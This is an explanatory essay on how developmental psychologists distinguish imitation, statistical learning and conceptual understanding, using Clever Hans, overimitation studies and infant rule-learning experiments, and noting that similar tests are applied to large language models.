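# How developmental psychologists tell imitation, pattern learning and understanding apart, and how the same tests apply to AI

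## How can the same behaviour have different psychological origins?

Developmental psychology studies how minds change with age, chiefly in infancy and childhood. Babies cannot report what they think, and small children report it badly, so researchers study what a child looks at, reaches for, copies or says. But the same behaviour can arise in several ways, and psychologists have spent more than a century designing experiments to distinguish them, in animals as well as children. Some now give such experiments to large language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The psychologist Michael Frank recommended this approach in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (2023) because it was unclear what abstractions lay behind the models' remarkable performance.

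Suppose an adult hides a toy duck under a cloth while a three-year-old watches, and then asks where the duck is. The child says it is still under there. The child may understand that objects continue to exist when they are out of sight. Or the child may be repeating what a sister said in the same game yesterday. That would be imitation, which means reproducing what another agent did or said. Or the child may have often played with cloths and found that things that went under them usually came out again. Learning how often things occur together or follow one another is called statistical learning, and it doesn't require any idea of why the duck should still be there. Adults also smile at children who say "still there", and children repeat what gets a smile. The adult may also have glanced at the cloth while asking, and the child may have followed the glance.

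Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) set out rival origins of this kind in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* and describe distinguishing them as the developmental psychologist's job. The origin that usually interests people is conceptual understanding, a representation of what something is or how it works that lets a child respond correctly in cases the child has never met, copied or been rewarded for. One answer about one duck is not evidence for conceptual understanding over the other origins, because all five would produce that answer.

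### Clever Hans

The standard example of how to separate such explanations is a horse called Hans. In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, was giving visitors free demonstrations of the stallion, which he had schooled for four years. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot, moving his head, or walking up to a placard or coloured cloth. When asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10. He also gave the factors of 28, told the time, matched dates to weekdays, and spelled words using a table that assigned each letter a row and a place. Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, reports that experienced educators judged him to be at the level of a child of 13 or 14.

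The obvious suspicion of fraud weakened when a zoologist named Schillings, who had arrived a sceptic, began to get right answers from the horse in von Osten's absence. Some people attributed the horse's answers to an exceptional rote memory, and others to von Osten's slouch hat, the hand he kept in his carrot pocket, body odour, or rays from the human brain.

In September a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, examined the horse. One member watched von Osten's head, another his eyes and another his right hand, and they saw no signal. In their report, they ruled out tricks and unintentional signs of any familiar kind, and recommended further investigation. They did not conclude that Hans could think, although much of the public read the report that way.

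Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions under which a signal could reach the horse, rather than looking for the signal itself. The commission had mostly not done this.

Pfungst began with questioners who did not know the answer. An experimenter held up a card with a numeral on it so that only Hans could see it, and Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner knew the numeral, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the answer. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so a tired or sulking horse would have done badly on both.

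The control failed once, when Hans gave the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates that his questioner had not worked out. The horse's keeper was standing nearby and knew the days for those four.

To find out which sense Hans was using to get information from the people around him, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders and stood where it could hear but not see him. In the 35 trials where Hans certainly could not see the questioner, he answered 6% correctly. When the questioner stepped forward into view, with the blinders still on, Hans answered 89% correctly. An earlier attempt had used smaller blinders, and in 39 of its 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. He answered 72% of those 39 correctly, so counting them as "unseen" would have led to the false conclusion that he did not need to see the questioner.

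Pfungst eventually found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up, often by less than a millimetre, and Hans stopped. Von Osten had no idea that he did this, and Pfungst didn't realise that he did it too until he had seen it in von Osten. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20 taps, Hans tapped 20 times. When he leaned forward without asking anything, Hans started tapping.

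### Making the explanations disagree

Pfungst's procedure can be used with children almost unchanged. The researcher writes down the rival explanations, looks for a situation in which they predict different behaviour, and keeps everything else the same. The table below compares the main explanations for Hans's behaviour. The last column concerns French, which von Osten had never taught him.

| Explanation | Questioner does not know the answer | Questioner knows it but is out of sight | Question in French, questioner knows the answer and is in view |
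|---|---|---|---|
| Hans works the answer out | right | right | wrong |
| Hans recalls a memorised answer | right, if practised | right, if practised | wrong |
| Hans responds to a visible movement | wrong | wrong | right |
| What happened | almost always wrong | almost always wrong | right, while the questioner expected success |

The French result is an anecdote and carries less weight than the two controlled series, but it is informative. One day Schillings said "Dis deux" and the horse tapped twice. He continued through the tens as far as *soixante* (60), but at *soixante-six* (66) he began to doubt, and the horse failed.

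The table also shows a gap in Pfungst's reasoning. He wrote that only a rational process could produce a right answer when the questioner didn't know it. Rote memory could do so just as well, and it would produce the same results as calculation in every column. Hans failed the test, so the gap didn't affect Pfungst's conclusion. If the horse had passed, Pfungst would have had to test him on sums he had never practised to tell calculation from memory.

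That is why developmental psychologists constantly use novel materials, such as an invented word or a machine that exists only in the laboratory, which no child can have heard an adult explain. A transfer test uses new material to which the concept applies but a learned routine does not. To check whether the child with the duck has merely learned to say "under the cloth", the experimenter can shut the duck in a drawer, or move it from the cloth to a pocket while the child watches. However, new material does not stop a subject from following the questioner's cues. Pfungst remarks that von Osten never asked Hans for the logarithm of 1000, but the horse could probably have used such cues to tap the correct answer, 3.

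A control condition is a version of a test that removes what one explanation needs and keeps what its rival needs. It must otherwise match the original test closely. Pfungst left the blinders on the horse in both versions and moved the questioner. If he had compared a horse in blinders with a horse without them, discomfort could have explained the failures.

Researchers can sometimes test two possible origins of a behaviour against each other. Yiu and colleagues offered a choice between an object that people associate with a task and an unfamiliar one that would do the job. An association is a learned link between two things that carries no information about why they go together. A child who relies on it should therefore pick the first object, while a child who considers what the objects can do should pick the second.

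Wrong answers can also help show where a behaviour comes from. An animal that can count should find 1 the easiest number, but Hans found it one of the hardest. In the first half of Pfungst's own sessions, Hans got 1 right 49% of the time and 2 right 92% of the time. This would make sense if the questioner was counting and Hans was responding to the release of the questioner's tension, because people who are tense with expectation find it difficult to relax at the first tap. In the second half of the sessions, the figure for 1 rose to 92% because Pfungst, rather than Hans, had improved.

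### Rich and lean interpretations

Psychologists can explain the same behaviour by conceptual understanding, which they call a rich interpretation, or by simpler processes, which they call a lean one. Disputes over which is right can last decades. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes one about infants in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. In 2007 Hamlin and colleagues showed babies a wooden shape with googly eyes struggling to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Nearly all the babies then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that infants as young as six months judge others by how they treat third parties. They had run controls for simpler explanations, such as a preference for upward movement.

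Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top, which those controls had not accounted for. In 2012 they ran the show with the bounce at the top, at the bottom, or in both places. Babies tended to choose the character from the episode with the bouncing, and split evenly when both episodes had it. Hamlin replied in 2015 that the new puppet shows differed from the originals in ways that might have kept infants from seeing that the climber had a goal. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper, which leaves both sides with much less to explain but does not confirm the bouncing explanation.

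While the evidence for competing interpretations is unsettled, researchers usually follow a rule that the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan published in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* in 1894. He held that nobody should explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it. Morgan's own dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. It had first done so by accident and learned the trick from there, though a visitor might have supposed that it understood latches.

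The reference article *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* argues that Morgan may have intended his rule, now called Morgan's canon, as nearly the opposite of the principle that the simplest explanation is best. Many people treat it as a version of that principle, but Morgan wrote that simplicity is "no necessary criterion" of truth. He conceded that reason often looks like the simpler explanation of what an animal does, and thought this was why people adopted it so naively.

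Clever Hans supports Morgan's point that an explanation can be lower on his psychological scale and still be much more complicated. The theory that the horse could do arithmetic is simple. The correct explanation involves people's involuntary head movements, a horse's ability to detect motion, years of carrot rewards, and the way human attention tenses and relaxes.

Morgan's canon also doesn't establish which lean explanation is right, and most of those proposed for Clever Hans in Berlin were wrong. Stumpf, for example, had expected the cue to be some kind of faint nasal whisper. Pfungst settled the matter by showing that the horse's performance collapsed when he removed the cue, and that he could get any number he liked by supplying it. A lean explanation that nobody has tested in this way is still a conjecture. A researcher who always prefers lean explanations will also miss understanding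 where it exists, especially in a child who has the concept but struggles with some other demand of the task.

A behaviour can also have several origins at once. Food gave Hans a reason to attend, a learned association linked the questioner's head movement to his tapping, and a fresh cue set off each answer. A schoolchild may recite from memory that seven eights are 56 and still understand multiplication well enough to work it out by adding. When an experiment takes away a cue, a mixture of origins tends to show up as a partial drop in accuracy. Hans fell from 98% to 8% when his questioner didn't know the answer, which left no room for a second source of right answers. If a group of children fell from 90% to 60% on a task where guessing yields 10%, the cue would explain some of their success and something else would explain the rest. The average might still hide some children who relied on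 the cue entirely and others who never used it, so researchers would have to check each child's pattern of answers.

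## Does a child who copies an action know why it works?

A toddler watches her father tap the lid of a jar, twist it off and take out a biscuit. Later she gets a biscuit out herself. Perhaps his handling of the jar only drew her attention to it, and she found out the rest by playing. Psychologists call this enhancement. Perhaps she learned from him that the lid comes off, then got it off in her own way. This is emulation, which means reproducing another agent's result by one's own means. Or she may have copied the twist of his hand, and perhaps the tap as well. This is imitation in the narrow sense of copying the actions themselves.

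Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, argue that emulation depends more on causal knowledge than imitation does, even though imitation gives the closest copy. An imitator only has to repeat the movements accurately enough, while an emulator reaches the same result differently and so has to work out how the parts of the task connect.

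Researchers test for imitation with an object that works equally well in two ways, and they show each child only one. Horner and Whiten, for example, used a small door that could either lift or slide aside. A child who has only noticed the door, or who only wants it open, has no reason to prefer the adult's method. If children in both groups mostly use the method they saw, they have copied the action.

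In a ghost display, the door opens with nobody touching it, for instance because a hidden experimenter pulls a thread, so the child sees a result but no action. If these children then open the door more often than children who saw no display, they can learn from the result alone. A failure to do so is harder to interpret, because removing the person also removes a reason to care about what happened. Meltzoff and Williamson (2010), in *The Importance of Imitation for Theories of Social-Cognitive Development*, report that infants are more likely to reproduce an event if they think a person caused it than if it happened by itself.

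The same difficulty arises with chimpanzees, which have a reputation as emulators. *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (Call, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2005) found that chimpanzees mainly reproduced results, while children often reproduced actions. Yet chimpanzees failed to reproduce what they had seen in the ghost experiments described in *Emulation, imitation, over-imitation and the scope of culture for child and chimpanzee*, although an animal that learned only from results should have been able to.

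### Completing an action that failed

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) showed some children an adult's failed attempts at an act, so they never saw the intended result. He gave forty 18-month-olds five objects built for the study, including a dumbbell that came apart when someone pulled hard on both ends. Ten children first saw an adult complete the intended act with each object. Another ten saw him try and fail three times with each one. With the dumbbell, one of his hands slipped off the end each time. He showed no sign of failure in his face or words. A third group of ten saw him handle the objects for just as long without attempting the act, and the last ten saw no demonstration.

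Each group had 50 chances to perform the acts. Children who had seen only failed attempts performed 40, and those who had seen successful ones performed 38. Children who had only seen the objects handled performed 10, and those who had seen no demonstration performed 12.

Children who were imitating in the narrow sense, by copying only the adult's movements, would have let their hands slip as the adult's had. They could not have been reproducing a result, because they had not seen one. Interest in things an adult had touched would also have raised the score of the group that only saw an adult handle the objects. However, these controls did not rule out a simpler explanation. Hands straining outwards on a dumbbell show which way to pull, so a child could pull the right way without thinking that the adult was trying to do anything.

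Meltzoff therefore built a device with pincers that gripped the dumbbell, pulled and slipped off much as the hands had done. Sixty more 18-month-olds took part, half watching the device and half watching a person. Of those who watched the person, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the device. Both groups watched the demonstration more than 98% of the time, so the device had kept the children's attention.

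Meltzoff concluded that children of this age already understand people, but not objects, in terms of goals. But the comparison lacks a group that saw the device succeed. Meltzoff and Williamson cite a later study by Slaughter and Corbett, in which 12- and 18-month-olds copied less from mechanical pincers than from human hands even when the pincers produced the result. Part of the drop from 60% to 10% may therefore come from a general reluctance to learn from pincers.

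Even on Meltzoff's interpretation, the children showed only that they knew what the adult wanted, not how the object worked. Children also readily copied acts with no evident purpose. Nine of the ten children who saw the adult only handle the objects repeated something the adult had done to fill the time, such as pressing the ends of the dumbbell inwards. Only two of the other 30 children did any of these things.

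### Touching a lamp with the forehead

Infants sometimes seem to judge whether a method is worth copying. In an earlier experiment by Meltzoff, an adult bent forward and switched on a light panel by touching it with their forehead. A week later, two-thirds of the 14-month-olds who had seen this did the same, while none in the control group did.

*Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2002) examined why infants in an earlier experiment had used their heads to turn on a lamp after seeing an adult do so, even though using a hand would have been easier. The researchers suspected that the infants had noticed the adult's free hands and inferred that using the head must have some advantage. In their version, the adult either rested her hands on the table or pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later,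 9 of the 13 infants who had seen her hands free used their heads, compared with 3 of the 14 who had seen her holding the blanket. All the infants also used their hands on the lamp. Gergely and colleagues concluded that infants copy an unusual method only if they see nothing in the adult's situation that explains it.

The groups were small, and two simpler explanations have since gained support. One is that the strange sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket may distract infants, so they take in less of the head touch. Researchers in Germany gave infants five minutes to get used to the blanket before the demonstration. According to the Max-Planck-Gesellschaft, their research organisation, copying then rose to around 70%, about the rate that Gergely and colleagues had found when the adult's hands were free. If infants had copied less because they understood that the blanket kept the adult's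 hands occupied, getting used to it should not have made them copy more.

The other explanation is that infants in the free-hands version copied the adult because they could easily make the same movement. A 14-month-old who leans forward to touch a lamp with the forehead tends to need both hands on the table for balance, and the adult's hands were on the table in that version. In 2011 Markus Paulus and colleagues, including Bekkering, tested 95 infants in five conditions that varied how well the adult's movement matched an infant's own abilities and how sensible the method looked. The match in movement predicted copying better than how sensible the method looked.

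Neither explanation denies that the blanket made a difference. They remove the need to suppose that infants had weighed up the adult's options.

### Copying steps that do nothing

Older children copy some steps even when they can see that the steps achieve nothing. Horner and Whiten tested 12 chimpanzees aged 2 to 6 at a sanctuary in Uganda, and 16 children aged 3 and 4 at nurseries in Scotland. An adult removed a bolt from the top of a box and pushed a stick into the hole beneath it, which led only to a barrier. She then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward. One box was transparent, so anyone could see that the steps at the top were pointless, while a second, opaque box hid this.

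Horner and Whiten measured how many of each subject's stick insertions went into the useless top hole. The table gives the median for each group.

| | Opaque box first, then transparent | Transparent box first, then opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 59%, then 6% | 0%, then 8% |
| Children | 71%, then 80% | 75%, then 80% |

Chimpanzees that began with the opaque box copied the useless step, then largely dropped it once they could see inside. Those that began with the transparent box mostly kept skipping the step when they moved to the opaque one. The children copied the useless step with both boxes. They also almost always used the adult's method to remove the bolt and open the door. The chimpanzees also favoured the method they had seen for opening the door, but less strongly.

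Horner and Whiten tried to remove the social reasons for copying. Children in a pilot study had said they thought the game was about copying, so in the main study the experimenter told the children to do whatever they thought necessary, said she would not be able to see them, and left the room. A hidden camera recorded what they did.

Copying steps that do not contribute to the result is called overimitation. The children's overimitation does not show that they knew less about causes than the chimpanzees did. Horner and Whiten point to earlier studies in which children of about this age correctly predicted which changes to an apparatus would matter. The chimpanzees needed to understand only a little about the box. In a separate test, they chose a rake that would reach food over one that would not in a median of 80% of trials, and a learned rule that a tool must touch the food would be enough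 for that.

### Mistaken belief, convention or affiliation?

In *The hidden structure of overimitation* (2007), Lyons, Young and Keil argued that children copy useless steps because they believe the steps work. On this account, children automatically treat whatever an adult does on purpose to an unfamiliar object as part of how the object works. This would usually help them learn quickly about devices whose workings are hidden, but it would mislead them whenever an adult did something unnecessary.

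Researchers first trained 3- to 5-year-olds to spot unnecessary steps. For example, an adult tapped a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised children who said the feather was unnecessary. The adult then opened a largely transparent puzzle object, adding a useless step, and left the child alone with it. Children performed the useless step much more often than a comparison group who had not seen the adult open the object. Those who had done best in training copied it as often as the rest.

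Lyons and colleagues then told the children that the study was over. The experimenter, apparently in a hurry, asked each child to check whether the toys were back inside the objects. Copying fell for one of the three objects but stayed well above the level of the comparison group. In another experiment, warning 29 new children not to do anything "silly and extra" made no significant difference. That experiment could have missed a moderate effect, because each child worked with only one of two objects.

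These results make it unlikely that children were just being polite. But children would also persist if they thought the useless step was a rule. Some psychologists therefore explain overimitation by social convention, meaning that the child thinks this is how people do it. Others explain it by affiliation, the child's wish to be close to the person they are copying or to be like them. The three explanations lead to different predictions.

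| Explanation | The step visibly cannot affect the reward | One adult uses the step, another omits it, and one of them stays | A puppet gets the reward without the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken causal belief | Child drops the step | Child drops it, whoever stays | Child does not object |
| Social convention | Child keeps the step | It matters little who stays | Child objects |
| Affiliation | Child keeps it if the adult is there | Child copies the adult who stays | Child does not object |

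*'Over-imitation'*, by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, reviews 54 studies, several of which create these situations. Lyons and colleagues, for instance, had an adult perform the useless step on a second container. When a bridge joined it to the container with the reward, 5-year-olds copied the step. When the bridge had a gap, they performed it no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. This supports the mistaken-belief explanation, but these children were alone and had been told to avoid silly extra steps. In other experiments, the adult stayed in the room and children copied steps that had no physical connection with the reward.

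Nielsen, Kapitány and Elkins found that children also copy steps that an adult adds after reaching the goal, when those steps can no longer help. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) used objects that were already familiar to their 5- to 8-year-olds, so there was little to misunderstand. Even so, 62% of the children copied a useless action at least once. Afterwards, children who had copied an action rated it as sillier than those who had not, which is hard to explain if they believed it worked.

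Children's wish to affiliate explains why their copying depends on who is present. Nielsen and Blank had children watch one adult get a reward using useless steps and another get it without them. One adult then left, and children tended to use the remaining adult's method. They had seen both methods work, so a mistaken belief that the steps were necessary would not explain why they copied the steps when the first adult stayed but skipped them when the second did.

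In experiments by Kenward and by Keupp and colleagues, children protested when a puppet left out the useless step, sometimes even after the puppet had achieved the goal. They protested more often when the adult had presented the sequence as a conventional activity than as a way of getting something done. A belief that there is a rule would explain these protests. Affiliation does not, because a child who only wants the adult to like them has no need to correct a puppet. Children can also set the rule aside. In another experiment by Keupp and colleagues, they copied a useless step less often when doing so meant the experimenter lost something valuable.

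Affiliation may also depend on the child knowing that there is a choice. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that children copied kind and unkind models equally at first, and preferred the kind ones only after they knew of several solutions. Whiten and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, found overimitation even in children and adults who had not interacted with the person they copied and did not know they were in an experiment.

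No single explanation covers all these results. Hoehl and colleagues conclude that overimitation is flexible, and that how often children overimitate depends on whether the situation directs them towards learning how something works or towards fitting in with other people.

Infants may connect copying with friendship well before the age at which most of these studies begin. Yasuda, Li and colleagues (2025), in *15‐Month‐Olds’ Understanding of Imitation in Social and Instrumental Contexts*, showed 15-month-olds animations in which a plain shape repeated the movements of one shape but not another. The infants looked longer when the copier later approached the shape it had not copied, and infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect.

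In a second version, the copier made the same movements, but this time they led round an obstacle to an object that changed colour when touched. Now the infants looked about equally long at both endings. To check whether the colour change had distracted them, Yasuda and colleagues added one to the first version, and a new group of infants again looked longer at the unexpected ending. The infants may have decided that a copier heading for an object was interested only in the object, or they may have been unable to see copying as social once an object was involved. The similar looking times don't show which explanation is right.

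### Age, culture and the choice of task

Speidel, Zimmermann and Green (2021) found that older preschoolers overimitated more than younger ones. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* reports that adults copy useless tool actions more faithfully than preschool children do. If overimitation came from ignorance of causes, we would expect it to fade as children learn more about them.

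The cross-cultural evidence is mixed. Frick, Clément and Gruber (2017), in *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*, asked 208 children aged 5 to 12, from a French city and from rural Serbia, to get a small bucket out of a jar. Children who failed watched an adult bend a pipe cleaner into a hook, and most then succeeded. For some of them, the adult had first circled the jar with a piece of string, which did nothing. About a third of these children copied the string action, and the researchers found no sign that this depended on the country. Boys copied it more than girls in both places.

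Frick and colleagues also cite a study by Berl and Hewlett in which children without formal schooling began to overimitate only at seven. School may teach children to do things the way an adult shows them. The similarity between the French and Serbian children does not rule this out, because they all went to school.

One-third is low for this kind of research, and the task may be the reason. Frick and colleagues found that around 60% of earlier studies had used Horner and Whiten's puzzle box, in which the same stick performs both the useful and the useless steps. A child who has seen the stick get the reward may assume that everything done with it helps. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* supports this explanation.

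Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation*, note that researchers typically record only whether a child reproduced an action, so a child who taps a box once gets the same score as a child who taps it five times. *The direct perception hypothesis* mentions an extreme case, a 3-year-old who twisted a useless pin 161 times. Marin and colleagues add that researchers rarely describe how the experimenter played with the children beforehand, although this may affect how much the children copy. Percentages from different laboratories are therefore a poor guide to how much children copy in one culture compared with another.

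### What a choice of steps reveals

We can sometimes learn more from the steps a child leaves out than from a complete copy. In 2011 Daphna Buchsbaum and colleagues showed preschool children an adult performing various three-step sequences on a toy that sometimes played music. For some children, the first step varied but the same last two steps always came before the music. These children often performed only those two steps, which nobody had shown them on their own. They had used the pattern across demonstrations to decide what to leave out.

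In a second experiment, Buchsbaum and colleagues kept the pattern the same and changed what the adult appeared to know. Children copied the whole sequence more often from a knowledgeable teacher than from someone who seemed to be figuring out how the toy worked. A teacher who knows the toy is unlikely to include a pointless step, so children can copy every step because they have reasoned about causes.

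Even children who overimitate may be selective about what they copy. In one of Lyons and colleagues' puzzles, an adult used an awkward handle to turn a wire cage, which was unnecessary. Of the children who turned the cage after seeing the adult use this handle, 78% used an easier grip. What children see first matters too. When Schleihauf and colleagues first showed 5-year-olds a short way to get a reward, the children performed no useless steps. A second adult then demonstrated a way that included useless steps. A few children adopted some of them, but overall the group performed them about as often as children who had seen no demonstration.

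Exact copying therefore does not show that a child is ignorant of causes. The child may know that a step is useless and still do it to follow a rule or to be like someone else. Selective copying is better evidence of what the child understands, if the researcher has ruled out simpler explanations, such as the distraction and balance that complicated the head-touch experiment.

A child who copies only the steps that matter may still not know why they matter. The children who left out the first step in Buchsbaum's experiment could have done so by tracking which steps came before the music, without any idea of how the toy worked. Similarly, a toddler who skips her father's tap and just twists the lid has shown that she knows which step opens that jar. To find out whether she knows why twisting works, a researcher could give her a jar with a hinged lid, which twisting will not open.

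## Has the learner memorised examples, tracked frequencies or grasped a rule?

A child who works out which steps on a toy come before the music is using statistical learning. Infants can do something similar with speech in their first year, which helps them find where words begin and end. This is hard because spoken words run together without gaps, so anyone who doesn't know the language hears one long stream of sound. However, the next syllable is usually easier to predict within a word than across a word boundary. In "pretty baby", *ty* often comes after *pre* because they belong to one word, while many different syllables can come after *ty* because many words can follow "pretty".

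The transitional probability from one syllable to another puts a number on this:

transitional probability from X to Y = times Y comes directly after X ÷ times X occurs

In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport tested whether 8-month-olds can use this information. They invented four words, *tupiro*, *golabu*, *bidaku* and *padoti*. A speech synthesiser ran 45 copies of each together in a monotone, without pauses and never with the same word twice in a row. The infants heard two minutes of *bidakupadotigolabubidaku* and so on. *Bi* occurs 45 times and *da* always comes next, so the transitional probability is 45 ÷ 45, or 1. *Ku* also occurs 45 times, but any of the other three words can come next, so *pa* follows it only about 15 times, a transitional probability of about 0.33. Such drops in probability were the only sign of where one word ended and the next began.

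The infants then heard single items, each repeated for as long as they looked towards a flashing light. Their parents wore headphones playing music, so they could not give the kind of signal that Clever Hans had used. Infants who have grown used to a sound tend to listen longer to a less familiar one. The 24 infants listened to the invented words for 8.0 seconds on average, and to the same syllables in a new order for 8.9 seconds.

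The infants could have done that by remembering which syllables had ever come together. The researchers therefore made new words for another 24 infants and compared them with "part-words", which straddled the boundary between two words. *Pigola*, for example, joined the end of *daropi* to the start of *golatu*. The infants had heard the part-words in the stream, but they still listened to them longer than to the words (7.6 seconds compared with 6.8).

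However, each word had occurred about three times as often as each part-word, so an infant who remembered only the most common three-syllable sequences would have passed. In 1998 the same researchers removed this difference by making two of the four words twice as common as the others. Each part-word that spanned the two common words then occurred exactly as often as each of the rarer words.

| Test item | Times heard | Probability of second syllable after first | Probability of third syllable after second |
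|---|---|---|---|
| Word, 1996 | 45 | 1 | 1 |
| Part-word, 1996 | about 15 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Rare word, 1998 | 45 | 1 | 1 |
| Part-word, 1998 | 45 | 0.5 | 1 |

Infants again listened longer to the part-words, so how often they had heard each item could not fully explain the result. They still may not have been tracking probabilities. Pierre Perruchet and Annie Vinter showed with a computer model that a learner can find the words in such a stream by storing chunks of it and forgetting those that don't recur often enough.

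Nobody had taught the infants, rewarded them or shown them what to do, which rules out several other explanations for a right answer. Aslin (2017) wrote in *Statistical learning* that dozens of studies had since confirmed this kind of learning in several species and through several senses.

### Patterns in syllables the infant has never heard

Transitional probabilities don't help with a new syllable, because the learner has never heard anything follow it. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues therefore used new syllables to test for another kind of learning. They played 7-month-olds two minutes of three-syllable "sentences". Some infants heard an ABA pattern, as in *ga ti ga* and *li na li*, and others heard an ABB pattern, as in *ga ti ti* and *li na na*. All the infants then heard both patterns in new syllables, such as *wo fe wo* and *wo fe fe*. Fifteen of the 16 listened longer to the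 unfamiliar pattern. On average, the infants listened to the unfamiliar pattern for 9.0 seconds and the familiar one for 6.3.

Marcus and colleagues noticed a gap in their own control. The vocal cords vibrate for the consonant *g* but not for *t*, and for *w* but not for *f*. An infant who had learned "voiced, unvoiced, voiced" from *ga ti ga* would recognise it in *wo fe wo* without knowing any rule about syllables. The researchers chose new syllables that removed the overlap, and again 15 of 16 infants listened longer to the unfamiliar pattern. Infants might also have been listening only for a doubled syllable, which ABB has and ABA lacks, so the researchers then compared ABB with AAB, which also has one. All 16 infants listened longer to the pattern that was new to them.

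Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants learn rules as well as statistics. They defined a rule as a relation between placeholders that holds whatever items fill them, such as "the third item is the same as the first". They also tried the task on a simple recurrent network, a small neural network that learns to predict the next item in a sequence. The network could not distinguish the patterns. It adjusted its connections for each syllable separately, so nothing it learned about *ga* carried over to *wo*.

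Other researchers soon built networks that could reproduce the infants' results. *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants and Neural Networks* (Altmann and Dienes, 1999) describes a network with an extra layer between its input and the part that had learned the sequences. During the test, the researchers froze what the network had learned about sequences and let it adjust only how it encoded the new syllables. Its predictions then came closer to the actual syllables when a sentence followed the pattern from training than when it didn't. *Neural Network Simulation of Infant Familiarization to Artificial Sentences* (Shultz and Bale, 2001) also reproduced the infants' results with a network that had no explicit rules or variables.

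The infants may also have responded to a feature of the sounds that Marcus and colleagues had not controlled. If *ga ti ti* and *wo fe fe* were both spoken loud, soft, soft, then loudness would connect the new syllables to the old ones. Or infants may hear whether each syllable repeats the one before it. An ABB sentence then becomes "different, same" and an AAB sentence becomes "same, different", whatever the syllables are. An infant who tracked how often those two sequences occurred would pass all three experiments. It is hard to say whether this infant is tracking a statistic or using a rule, because "same" doesn't depend on which syllable is repeated. *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (Alhama and Zuidema, 2019) compares rival models from two decades of this dispute.

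Meanwhile, the result was becoming less secure. In *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew‐Williams (2018) pooled 63 experiments with 1,318 infants and found an average effect only about a quarter of the size that Marcus and colleagues had first found. They also warned that journals may have favoured positive results. Infants were most likely to learn such patterns from things that mean something to them, such as speech or pictures of dogs.

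Geambașu, Spit and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the original syllables and 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories (*Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, 2023). The infants listened to the unfamiliar pattern for 6.6 seconds and the familiar one for 6.5 seconds.

*ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) reports a still larger attempt, in which 30 laboratories analysed data from 650 infants aged 5 to 12 months, from homes with 33 different main languages. The data were about 30 times more probable if infants had no preference than if they had one. Neither the infants' age nor their exposure to several languages made a difference. One laboratory accidentally played the training sentences for four minutes instead of two, and its infants showed no sign of learning either. Researchers tested 86 of the infants again six months later and still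 found no evidence of rule learning (*Brief Report*).

Infants may still be able to learn an abstract pattern despite these failures. Geambașu and colleagues suggest that Dutch infants may have spent their two minutes getting used to the synthetic English syllables. That explanation fits the 2026 study less well, because its syllables used sounds common to many languages. Some other property of the new recordings may have interfered, but the choice of recordings should make little difference to a learner who has grasped a rule about any two syllables. Researchers have long argued over whether infants used a rule or a statistic, but most infants may not have the preference that they were trying to explain.

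The examples a learner hears can also make a narrow pattern as reasonable as a broad one. Geambașu and colleagues describe an experiment with 9-month-olds that LouAnn Gerken published in 2006. Infants who heard *ledile*, *wijewi*, *jiliji* and *dewede* recognised the ABA pattern in new syllables, but those who heard *ledile*, *widiwi*, *jidiji* and *dedide* did not. Every word in the second set has *di* in the middle, so it was reasonable for an infant to expect *di* in later words.

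### Wugs and handfuls of toys

Listening times are weak evidence, but researchers can ask older children to produce an answer instead. In 1958 Jean Berko showed children aged about four to seven a drawing of a birdlike creature and told them it was a wug. She then showed them two of the creatures and asked them to finish the sentence "There are two..." About nine in ten correctly said "wugs", which they could not have been repeating because they had never heard the word.

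Berko also asked for the plurals of "glass", which the children knew, and of "tass", which she had invented. About nine in ten said "glasses", but only about a third said "tasses". Most of the rest repeated "tass". If she had tested only familiar words, these children would have seemed to know how to form plurals of words ending in *s*, when many of them had apparently learned "glasses" as a single item. The same children could therefore have a rule that they applied to new words in one group and rely on memory for another group.

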